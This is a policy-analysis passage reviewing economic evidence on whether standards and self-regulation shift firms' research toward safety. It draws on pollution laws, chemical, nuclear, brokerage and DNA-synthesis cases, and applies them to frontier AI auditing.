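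A simple comparison could understate how much standards affect research spending. Strong companies may lobby for standards that suit what they are already building, so they have no need to hold back spending until the standard comes out. Canayaz and Wang therefore needed what economists call an instrument, which here means something that changed the number of standards but had nothing to do with companies' own plans.

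Canayaz and Wang used seats on the United Nations Security Council to predict changes in how many AI standards ISO committees publish. One country, called the secretariat, runs each committee and strongly influences its agenda. The United States, Britain and France run several of these committees and have permanent Council seats. Ten other seats rotate among countries for two-year terms. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rises by 59% when it joins the Council, presumably because the United States wants its vote. Canayaz and Wang suppose that such a country also becomes more helpful when it votes on AI standards, which usually need a two-thirds majority. In 2021, for example, five of the 44 countries on American-run committees had rotating seats. If that number rises, the committees should publish more standards the following year.

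The number of standards did rise and fall in this way. Using only the changes that Council rotations predicted, Canayaz and Wang estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in standards increased research spending by 0.28 standard deviations among companies based in the country that ran the committees.

That means a more than fivefold rise in the number of standards is associated with extra research spending worth about 2.9% of a company's assets. The average company in the sample spent 5.3% of its assets on research, so the estimate implies an increase of more than half. In a conference discussion of *Crafting an AI Compass*, the economist Laura Veldkamp (2024) remarked that the effects seemed small. If anything, an increase of this size is suspiciously large for voluntary documents about matters such as data formats.

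### What the estimates show about safety standards

Canayaz and Wang also sorted the standards by the words in their titles. The table converts some of their estimates into the rough effect of doubling the number of standards of each type.

| Type of standard | Change in research spending, in percentage points of assets | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All types | +1.1 | Yes |
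| Machine learning | +3.6 | No |
| Data interchange | +0.7 | Yes |
| Automation | +0.7 | Yes |
| Programming languages | −9.5 | No |
| Ethics and accountability | −5.3 | No |
| Privacy | −6.5 | Yes |

Safety standards fall under ethics and accountability, a category that also covers governance, security and how well people can understand an AI system's decisions. The estimate for this category is negative, but its margin of error runs from a cut of about 15 points to a rise of about 5, so it gives no useful evidence on whether safety standards encourage or discourage research.

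A one-standard-deviation rise in privacy standards cut research spending by 0.61 standard deviations, a statistically significant effect that Canayaz and Wang attribute to the standards' limits on the use of data. The size of the effect is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of privacy standards would reduce research spending by 6.5% of assets, which is more than the average company spends on research.

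Results for individual committees add to the doubts. Standards from the committee responsible for data interchange seem to lower research spending, even though standards with titles about data interchange seem to raise it. Standards from the AI committee, which later wrote ISO/IEC 42001, also seem to lower it, by about 1.3 points for each doubling, but that estimate is based on only 16 of the 5,456 standards.

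Even if total research spending really fell, firms could still have shifted toward safer work. Suppose a privacy standard leads a company to cut its research budget from $100 million to $90 million while raising its privacy research from $5 million to $10 million. Total spending falls by a tenth, but the share going to privacy more than doubles. Canayaz and Wang's company data contain only total research spending, so they can't be used to detect such a shift.

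The data cover AI investment by country in 36 categories. Investment in cybersecurity and privacy grew with the number of standards, but so did investment in robotics, manufacturing and face recognition. This looks more like general growth than a shift toward safety.

### Doubts about the Security Council method

The study has more than 67,000 yearly observations of company research spending, but the instrument varies in only three countries over six years, so the result depends on about 18 distinct values. American companies account for most of the result. When Canayaz and Wang compared only British and French companies with companies in other countries that run committees, the estimate fell by about two-fifths and was no longer statistically significant.

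With so few countries, anything else that affected American companies in particular years could distort the result. Canayaz and Wang control for events that affected a whole industry worldwide, but those controls can't remove the effect of something specific to America, such as a boom in technology spending during the pandemic. As a check, they repeated the calculation for Germany, Japan and four other countries that run committees but have no permanent Council seat, and found no effect, as they should if the method works.

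The timing is also odd. An international standard goes through several drafts and votes, so a country that joins the Council one year has little time to affect the standards published the next. Canayaz and Wang also find that AI patent grants rose in the same year as the standards appeared. Patent offices usually take years to grant a patent, so the inventors must have done most of that work before then.

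The study's results are also hard to interpret. Companies everywhere can read the same international standard, so the study measures how much companies in the leading country gained compared with companies elsewhere. Veldkamp asks whether investment rose overall or whether leading countries took profits from others. She also asks whether companies had merely postponed spending while the committees wrote the standards. Canayaz and Wang's own theory predicts such a delay, because a company that can't easily recover its investment waits to spend until a standard settles which of two competing technologies will win.

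Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago (2022) give another reason to expect a temporary effect. They matched the wording of patents to the wording of new standards to identify the firms already closest to the chosen technology. Those firms gained sales and market share, but only those in very competitive markets raised their research spending. The gains faded because the standard also gave rivals a common base for catching up.

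Finally, Canayaz and Wang count the standards that committees publish, whether or not firms use them. Few firms have adopted formal AI standards, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Many of the standards in the count also have little to do with AI as most people understand it. More than half came from two committees, one for industrial data and the other for the JPEG and MPEG media formats. The data end in 2022, before any frontier developer had published a safety framework. The study is the most direct evidence available on AI standards and research budgets, but it is weak evidence about safety standards for frontier developers.

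### Pollution laws and research budgets

Pollution laws are a better test of whether a common safety rule changes research, because they bind every firm they cover and aim to prevent harm to people outside the firm. In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that such laws can make firms more inventive. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) examined this claim using data on American manufacturing industries from the 1970s to 1991, comparing each industry's spending on pollution control with its research spending and patents soon afterwards.

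When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending rose by about 1.5%. This result appeared only in comparisons of the same industry over time. Industries that spent more on pollution control than others did less research, because heavily polluting industries such as metals tend to be less research-intensive anyway. The effect was strongly positive for electronic components, negative for fabricated metal products and close to zero for motor vehicles.

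Jaffe and Palmer found no effect on the number of patents. The extra research may have produced little, or it may have led to process improvements that firms didn't patent. The patent data were also crude, since the patent office guessed each patent's industry from its technology. A new fuel-injection controller from General Motors would probably have counted as electronics.

Jaffe and Palmer's study measured each industry's total research, so it can't show whether the direction of research changed. They could not tell whether the extra spending was "merely an expensive diversion" from firms' other research or a sign of fresh thinking about products and processes. They also point out that the supply of researchers is limited in the short run, so more research in heavily regulated industries may mean less elsewhere.

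From 1973 to 1994, the US National Science Foundation surveyed manufacturers on how much of their research was aimed at reducing pollution. Grover (2013), in *Do market-based instruments really induce more environmental R&D?*, used the answers for about 30 industries and found that under the strict rules of the 1970s, an extra $1 million of spending on pollution control was associated with about 0.05% more research on reducing pollution.

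The average industry in his data spent $888 million a year on pollution control (in 1992 dollars) and $87 million on pollution research, including some government money. If its control spending rose by 10%, or $89 million, its pollution research would rise by about $4 million. So each extra dollar of pollution control went with less than five cents of research. Firms spent most of their pollution control money on buying and running equipment. An AI safety standard could similarly lead firms to spend a lot more on tests and monitoring but only a little more on better safety methods.

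These figures also give some reason to doubt Jaffe and Palmer's result. The average industry in Grover's data spent about $5.1 billion a year on other research. By Jaffe and Palmer's estimate, a 10% rise in spending on pollution control would increase total research by about $75 million, far more than the $4 million of extra pollution research. Firms may have redesigned whole products to comply and counted the work as ordinary research. Or something else may have raised both kinds of spending.

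### When firms can comply without research

Private spending on pollution research peaked at about $2 billion a year around 1979, declined through the 1980s, and fell sharply around 1990. Firms' other research kept growing, so the share of research going to pollution control fell even though pollution laws remained in force.

Grover thinks more flexible rules were partly responsible. In the 1970s, regulators more or less required many power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas. From 1990, plants could instead buy permits or burn cleaner fuel. This was cheaper for many plants, which then had less reason to pay for research into better scrubbers. He estimates that pollution control spending had a 46% weaker effect on pollution research under market-based rules than under the rigid rules of the 1970s.

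This estimate is less certain than it looks, because Grover represents the rules by three periods of time, and anything else that changed between those periods could account for some of the difference. But it is plausible that firms do less research when they can comply by using something that already exists. Grover does not conclude that flexible rules are bad. The aim of a pollution law is to cut pollution cheaply, and research is useful only if it helps to do that.

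The same reasoning applies to AI. If a standard requires developers to prevent a kind of misuse that existing filters already catch, they will buy or copy a filter. That may be a good outcome, but it adds little safety research. A developer that must show that its model won't escape human control can't copy a solution, because nobody has one. Such a requirement could lead to much more research, provided the developer can't satisfy it with a weak test.

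Studies of a standard's effects should also cover firms it doesn't regulate. Pollution research by machinery makers began to rise in the late 1980s, while it was falling at chemical, oil and metal companies. Grover suggests that some of the research moved to suppliers, which could do it more cheaply. A standard for AI developers might similarly increase research at auditing firms and safety start-ups, which a survey of developers alone would miss.

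### Car exhaust limits and fuel prices

The American car exhaust limits of 1970 are a clearer example of a rule that demanded new technology. Congress required carmakers to cut three pollutants from all new cars by 90% by the 1976 model year, and threatened very large penalties. At first, a company could not meet the limits by averaging its cleaner and dirtier models or buying credits from a rival. In 1969, the government had sued the carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The limits pushed them to develop devices such as the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust before it leaves the car.

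This history suggests that a binding limit with a deadline can force an industry to work on a safety technology it has neglected. It doesn't show how much research the limits caused, because every carmaker had to meet them, leaving no unregulated group for comparison. Jaffe and Palmer's figures don't help, because they cover pollution from factories but not from cars.

Inspectors could also measure whether a car met the rule by testing its exhaust, so carmakers knew exactly what their research had to achieve. AI standards lack this advantage because nobody can yet measure loss of control over AI systems in that way.

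The best evidence of a change in direction comes from fuel prices. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) sorted several decades of car industry patents from 80 countries into "dirty" patents, for internal combustion engines, and "clean" patents, for electric, hybrid or hydrogen cars and similar technologies. Firms that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to produce more clean patents and fewer dirty ones.

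The fall in dirty patents makes this persuasive, because a rise in clean patents alone might have meant that the industry was inventing more of everything. People who hope AI standards will move money toward safety would like to see the same pattern, with one line of research growing while the other shrinks.

However, the cause was the price of fuel, not a standard or a limit on emissions. When fuel is expensive, drivers want more efficient cars, so carmakers can earn more by inventing them. Frontier AI developers have no equally strong reward for preventing catastrophes that would mostly harm people other than their customers. Liability or insurance premiums that rose with a model's danger would resemble a fuel tax more closely than a voluntary code would.

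Aghion and colleagues also found that research tends to continue in the direction it has already taken. Firms with a history of clean inventions produced more of them, and so did firms that could draw on clean inventions by others. If AI research works the same way, developers with large capability teams will tend to keep funding that work, and a weak standard may not change much. But a standard that got safety research going could have lasting effects, because each result would make the next project easier. That is a good reason to act early, before capability research gets even further ahead.

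### Laws and standards in uncertain markets

There is better evidence on laws and prices than on voluntary standards. In 2017, Blind, Petersen and Riillo used survey data from companies to compare how formal standards and regulation affect innovation efficiency, or roughly how much innovation a firm gets for what it spends. They found that the difference was more complicated than standards simply acting as weaker laws.

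In highly uncertain markets, standards were associated with greater efficiency and regulation with less. In more predictable markets, the reverse was true. A likely explanation is that lawmakers struggle to write good rules for a technology that keeps changing, while the engineers on a standards committee know more about it. Once the technology has settled down, lawmakers can catch up, and established firms may use standards to protect themselves.

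The AI market is highly uncertain, so Canayaz and Wang infer from this result that standards could do more than government regulation to promote AI innovation. They may be right, but a developer could become more efficient at making its models more capable without doing any more safety research. Survey results of this kind also can't rule out that firms that were already efficient were better at dealing with standards.

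The details of a rule may matter more than whether it is a law or a standard. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a think-tank review, lists 12 conditions that influence whether a pollution rule leads to new technology. Where conditions are favourable, it advises governments to set long-term goals, assuming that innovation will make them cheaper to meet, and then to be patient. Patience is harder to recommend for AI, because the danger a ten-year goal was meant to prevent might arrive before the deadline.

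### More research, different research or a new label

Suppose an AI developer spends $10 billion a year on research and reports that $500 million of it is for safety. A standard takes effect, and the next year the developer reports $800 million. The developer may have found new money for safety research, moved money from other projects, or started to describe existing projects as safety work.

| Annual spending, $ million | Before | New money | Money moved | New label |
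| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported safety research | 500 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Reported other research | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,200 | 9,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Safety research by the old definition | 500 | 800 | 800 | 500 |

The total shows whether the developer spent more overall. The reported figures look the same whether the developer moved money or changed labels, and only the last row shows which happened. To fill in that row, someone has to apply the same definition to projects from both years.

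Relabelling work as safety research need not be dishonest, because a lot of AI research has more than one purpose. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. The developer may have had no reason to call this safety research before the standard, but now has a good reason to, since it can show regulators and customers how much it spends on safety research.

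The National Science Foundation faced the same problem when it surveyed firms' spending on pollution research. It told firms to count the whole cost of a project if its only purpose was to reduce pollution, and only the pollution-related part if it had several purposes. If firms couldn't separate the costs, they were to count the whole project if reducing pollution was more than half its purpose, and otherwise leave it out. The survey excluded research on saving energy or protecting workers.

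This is a good starting point for AI, but the rule for inseparable costs is easy to exploit. A developer with a $100 million project on following instructions would report nothing if it judged safety to be 45% of the project's purpose. If it raised that estimate to 55% the next year, it would report the full $100 million, although the work had not changed. Three such projects would account for the entire $300 million increase in the table.

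The choice of definition can even reverse the measured trend. American pollution research fell after 1979 by the survey's narrow definition, but Grover notes that studies with broader definitions of environmental innovation suggest that it rose. Some of these studies count renewable energy, which firms may develop to sell electricity or to save fuel. A broad definition of AI safety research could produce a similar apparent rise by including ordinary work on reliability.

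Firms also had less reason to exaggerate in the pollution survey than AI developers would have in a public report. The foundation withheld some figures that could have identified individual companies, so a firm gained no public credit for reporting a high number. A statistical agency could collect AI research spending the same way and publish only industry totals.

### Spending data that could settle the question

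No frontier developer publishes a safety budget detailed enough to separate these outcomes. Separating them would require records, beginning at least a year before the standard took effect, of each research project's purpose, start date, staff hours and computing power used. The records would also have to show what those staff and computers had been doing before the project.

The last item would identify money that a developer had moved from one kind of research to another. A developer has changed direction if 50 of its researchers left a project on faster training to start one on detecting deception, but not if they were already working on deception and only their team's name changed.

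An outside reviewer could check whether a developer had merely relabelled existing work as safety research. The developer would remove the dates and team names from a sample of old and new project descriptions and mix them together. The reviewer would then use a single definition to decide which projects were safety research. If the developer's reported safety share had risen from 5% to 8% but the reviewer found 5% in both years, the increase came only from relabelling.

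The records should separate research from compliance, as the pollution data did. Running a required test on a new model is compliance, while inventing a better test is research. Without that distinction, a standard that doubled testing would appear to shift research toward safety even if nobody had learned anything new.

Research hours matter as well as spending, because experienced safety researchers are scarce. If a standard makes every developer try to hire them at once, their pay will rise. A developer could then spend 30% more on safety research and get only 5% more research hours.

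Researchers would still need to show that the standard caused the change. As with decision costs, the best way is to compare work that the standard covers with work that it doesn't, within the same firm. The EU's code, for instance, requires developers to assess the risk of biological weapons but does not single out bad medical advice. If the code caused a rise in safety research, work on preventing biological misuse should grow faster than work on making medical answers accurate. If both grow at the same rate, the developer would probably have spent the money anyway.

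## Does industry self-regulation work without penalties?

A standard can change research only if firms follow it, and several of the commitments that AI developers have signed carry no penalty for breaking them. Other industries have decades of experience with self-regulation. Chemical makers wrote a common safety code that their trade association barely enforced. Nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect and grade their plants. American stockbrokers must by law belong to a body that can expel them. Companies that make custom DNA have agreed to screen orders.

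| | Chemicals: Responsible Care | Nuclear power: the operators' institute | Brokers: FINRA | DNA: the gene synthesis consortium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What prompted it | The Bhopal gas leak and falling public trust | The Three Mile Island accident | The 1929 crash and the frauds it exposed | Fear that someone could order a virus's genes by post |
| Who joined | 130 to 160 American firms in the 1990s | Every American nuclear utility | More than 3,000 firms, by law | Volunteers, including most of the largest suppliers |
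| Who inspected | Members themselves; outside certifiers from 2005 | Teams that include staff from other utilities | FINRA's own examiners | Members check their own orders |
| What a breach cost | Expulsion in theory, but the association never used it | Embarrassment, higher premiums, federal attention | Fines, suspension or a ban from the industry | At most, loss of membership |
| What people measured | Emissions and accidents, against non-members | Shutdowns and radiation doses, before and after | Disciplinary records | Whether suppliers filled test orders |

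### Chemicals: a code that members marked themselves

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and polls found that most people did not distinguish one company from another. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's American trade association responded by adopting Responsible Care, a programme that had started in Canada, and required its members to take part.

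Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. One board member of the association called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The codes listed actions firms had to take but set no results they had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year.

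King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used toxic emissions reports filed between 1987 and 1996 by 3,606 American plants, inside and outside the association, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and counted it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

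Large firms and firms with well-known names were more likely to join, presumably because the industry's bad reputation hurt them most. Firms that were dirtier than others in their branch were also more likely to join. This fits the critics' prediction that careless firms would use a voluntary code as cover, though dirty firms might also join because they have the most to learn.

Firms that joined Responsible Care then cut their emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison is fairer but has little statistical power, because only firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996 could affect it. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' emissions cuts than that it slowed them.

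The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and they fell faster after 1990. But non-members accounted for the faster decline, while members improved about as quickly as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used a longer record covering 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, and reached a harsher conclusion. Plants whose owners took part emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Emissions across the sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the gap equals nearly four years of that decline.

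To reach this figure, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to separate the effect of membership from the kind of firm that joins. An earlier version of their paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method using Dow Chemical. If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, its plant in Louisiana also enters the programme, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's later emissions are therefore a fairer test of the effect of membership.

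The method fails if events at one plant directly affect the other. Dow might move dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, making the programme look worse than it was, or use in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey, making the programme look better. The exact figure is also uncertain because the earlier version, which covered fewer plants, mostly found no difference in pollution between members' and non-members' plants of the same size. None of these estimates shows that the programme reduced pollution.

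The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. A simpler method, which compared members' plants with similar non-members' plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

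The large gap between the two estimates is a reason for caution. The higher one depends on the assumption that pressure from pollution regulators affects accidents only by making a firm more likely to join. But a firm under that pressure might well become more careful about everything.

Still, the code plausibly did more to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion damages the firm's own plant and gets into the newspapers, while few people notice a slow leak of solvent. Concern about the industry's reputation had prompted the programme, and the programme seems to have protected that reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others. King and Lenox had warned that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see the problem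 without solving it.

### When outside certification became compulsory

By 2002 the association accepted that the programme needed to change. By then, laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original codes, up from 13% in 1988 (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). Starting in 2005, it replaced self-assessment with compulsory certification, which required accredited outside auditors to visit each firm's headquarters and some of its plants. Every member had to be certified by the end of 2007 and renew its certification every three years.

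Most critics of self-regulation recommend third-party certification, but it made no measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions compared with plants outside the programme. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

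The auditors checked that a firm had a system for setting goals and tracking its progress, not the results these studies measured, and the firm still chose the goals. ISO/IEC 42001, the general management standard for AI, has the same limitation. By then, the law also covered most of the programme's original content, which left less for certification to improve. Firms had also known since 2002 that audits were coming, so any that prepared early would have improved before the period the studies measured.

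Outside certification has a better record elsewhere. Vidovic and her colleagues describe two careful studies of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. A third study found little effect. Certification is voluntary, so it may attract firms that already intend to improve.

### Nuclear power: grades in front of 26 chief executives

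In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" alongside stricter federal rules, and by December the utilities had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry. Officials told him that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

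The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. It reported that INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 people: a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for up to two years, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing the report. On site, the team watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO discouraged the team from working through a checklist.

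INPO then graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. Every year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. About 40% of sites got a 1, and nearly all the rest got a 2 or 3. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, with a larger audience, INPO announced only the sites that had earned a 1.

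The grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. American nuclear utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own jointly. The insurer had access to INPO's ratings and charged lower premiums to sites with good ones. A utility that left INPO would have had to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and would probably have risked losing its cover. By 2011 no utility had tried to leave. INPO can also suspend a member, but it had never needed to, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

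INPO had the backing of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them. The NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting it, a panel that INPO had convened criticized the plan so severely that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

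That episode gave INPO its authority within the industry, but it took more than three years and required a federal order. INPO rarely used penalties, but it is not an example of self-regulation without them.

According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical nuclear plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

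It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined at the same time, so there were no non-members to compare them with, unlike in the chemical industry. Federal regulation also changed after Three Mile Island, and utilities had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, studied how the risk of unplanned outages changed after the accident. This risk is a good measure of safety because most unplanned outages begin with an emergency shutdown that strains the equipment. But comparing the years before and after 1979 can't separate INPO's effect from the other changes.

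INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers found serious damage to the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which INPO later blamed partly on a poor safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that an inspector paid by the industry has a conflict of interest.

Outsiders can't easily check that complaint, because the reports are secret. When a campaign group sued to see the NRC's copies, witnesses testified that plant staff would be less frank if the public could read what they said, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). The witnesses may have been right, but secrecy still leaves the public relying on the NRC to act on the reports.

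In April, Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, where membership is voluntary. The older utilities lived through Three Mile Island together. A start-up with a new kind of reactor may not feel that it shares their reputation, even though an accident at its plant would still hurt the older utilities.

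### Brokers: a body that can end careers

FINRA, the model for the planned AI authority, is a private body with public powers. It grew out of a 1938 law that let brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision, and it took its present form in 2007. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public has to belong. FINRA writes rules, examines its members, and can fine firms and individuals, suspend them, or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve its rules and can review its punishments.

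A broker who leaves FINRA has to stop trading with the public, so brokers can't escape a fine by resigning, as a chemical company could have done by leaving its trade association. If penalties were enough to make self-regulation work, FINRA's members should behave very well.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) provides the best evidence on how financial advisers behave. It covers the records of everyone registered as an adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as selling a client an unsuitable investment or trading without permission. Roughly a third of those were repeat offenders, and an adviser with a past offence was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit a new one.

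About half of offenders lost their jobs, and 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. Roughly 70 of every 100 offenders were therefore still advising clients a year later. The firms that hired them tended to have worse records already, a pattern the economists call "matching on misconduct".

These figures don't measure how much misconduct FINRA prevents, because there is no similar country without a FINRA to compare with. Misconduct might be far more common without it. Strict disclosure rules also make the record look worse by bringing more offences to light. But the study shows that offenders can keep working in an industry even when its regulator has the power to remove them.

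The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a version of this problem with the auditors it certifies, if developers can choose among them. An auditor dropped by one developer for being too lenient might then be hired by another that wanted leniency. To prevent this, the authority would have to track auditors' records and withdraw certificates, or assign auditors to developers itself.

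### DNA synthesis: paying to turn customers away

Biologists can send a genetic sequence to a company as text and get the DNA back in the post. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian bought a short piece of smallpox DNA this way and had it delivered to a London address. The piece was harmless, but the purchase showed how little the supplier had checked. In 2009 several leading suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol for screening orders.

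Under the protocol, a member compares each gene that a customer orders with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the software finds a match, someone trained in biology decides whether the order is legitimate, and the company refuses it if it isn't. Members keep records so that investigators can trace a suspicious order.

Human review is expensive because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless ones, so the software raises many false alarms. If the software flags 4% of orders and each flagged order takes $150 of a specialist's time to resolve, review costs an average of $6 per order. That is 2% of the price of a $300 order, but it would be 10% if better technology cut the price to $60.

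A supplier that doesn't screen can therefore charge less and deliver sooner. Some honest customers will choose the cheaper firm because they gain nothing personally from having their orders checked, and so will anyone with something to hide. The consortium can't stop this, because it has no power over firms that never joined, and its members pay for all the screening even though everyone benefits. Supporters of common AI standards worry about the same competitive pressure, which in this market is visible in the prices firms charge.

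The members deserve credit for continuing to screen at all. But in 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which the researchers had disguised with simple tricks. The buyers were genuine biosecurity researchers, so a supplier that looked into them might reasonably have agreed to sell. Still, if the industry's checks had worked as intended, suppliers would have questioned more of the orders.

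The common protocol has made it easier to fix weaknesses. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, a team led by Microsoft described using AI tools to redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. The team worked with the software's makers to fix the problem before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to be dangerous. If every supplier had used its own private method, the team would have had to find and fix the weaknesses in each one separately.

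Governments have moved to help the firms that screen. American guidance from 2010 was voluntary, as is British guidance from 2024. A White House framework of April 2024 went further by telling researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and to make loss of research funding a possible penalty. Placing the requirement on customers gives careful suppliers a protected market without requiring the government to inspect every laboratory that makes DNA. It does not reach private buyers or the cheap suppliers who sell to them.

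### Which features go with success

Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, later listed three features that effective programmes share. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, these programmes have an outside force to discipline members, such as campaign groups or the threat of regulation. They also judge compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have a forum for writing new rules. INPO fits this description well, but the early Responsible Care had little beyond the forum.

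A shared reputation helps explain why firms start self-regulatory bodies, but it isn't enough to make them work. Chemical firms shared a reputation as much as nuclear utilities did, yet their self-regulation was less effective.

Having few members probably matters more. Shame works on 26 chief executives who meet every year and each have a reason to care about the worst plant. It would work less well on FINRA's 3,000 members. The chemical association's Responsible Care program also relied on peer pressure, and the Deepwater Horizon commission cited a study that credited the program's success to it, but the emissions data give little support to that view. Chemical executives had no inspector's grades to confront one another with, only each firm's self-assessment.

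Outside inspection is useful if the inspectors look at the danger itself. Responsible Care's certifiers came from independent firms and checked paperwork, with no visible result. INPO's inspectors watched people run reactors. They came largely from the industry, so they were less independent but knew much more, and INPO matched industry salaries to retain that expertise.

The strongest case is for keeping a regulator in reserve, provided that the regulator is willing to act. The Deepwater Horizon commission gives two examples of regulators that were unwilling. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The Environmental Protection Agency let electric utilities manage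 coal ash under their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of coal ash.

Four cases are too few to show which of these features matters most. INPO has the most impressive results, and it is the only one of the four that combines a shared reputation, few members, expert inspection and a strong regulator. Any of those features, or something else about nuclear power, could be responsible. Rees noted that regulation kept utilities from competing hard with one another. Their plants also stay in one place and use a small number of designs, and running them safely tends to make them more profitable. The oil commission thought the oil industry differed enough in these ways to need a modified version of INPO.

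The negative finding is better supported. Researchers compared thousands of chemical plants, some covered by an industry code with no inspections or real penalties and some not, and did not find that the code reduced pollution. The result comes from one industry in one country, but the data are far better than any available for AI.

### What the AI plans have and lack

AI developers are similar in number to nuclear utilities. Six companies are behind the White House accord and three are behind the Standards Authority. Their chief executives already meet, so nothing practical prevents an inspector from showing them each other's grades.

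AI companies only partly share a reputation. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But after a smaller failure, customers can switch to a rival, so each company has some reason to welcome the others' setbacks. Utilities in the 1980s, by contrast, had little to gain from a competitor's shutdown.

Because each company's auditor will work to that company's own standards, the accord is closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than to INPO. The industry should be able to afford something better. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, or a little under $1 million per reactor. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects a single deep audit of an AI developer to cost about as much as INPO spent per reactor.

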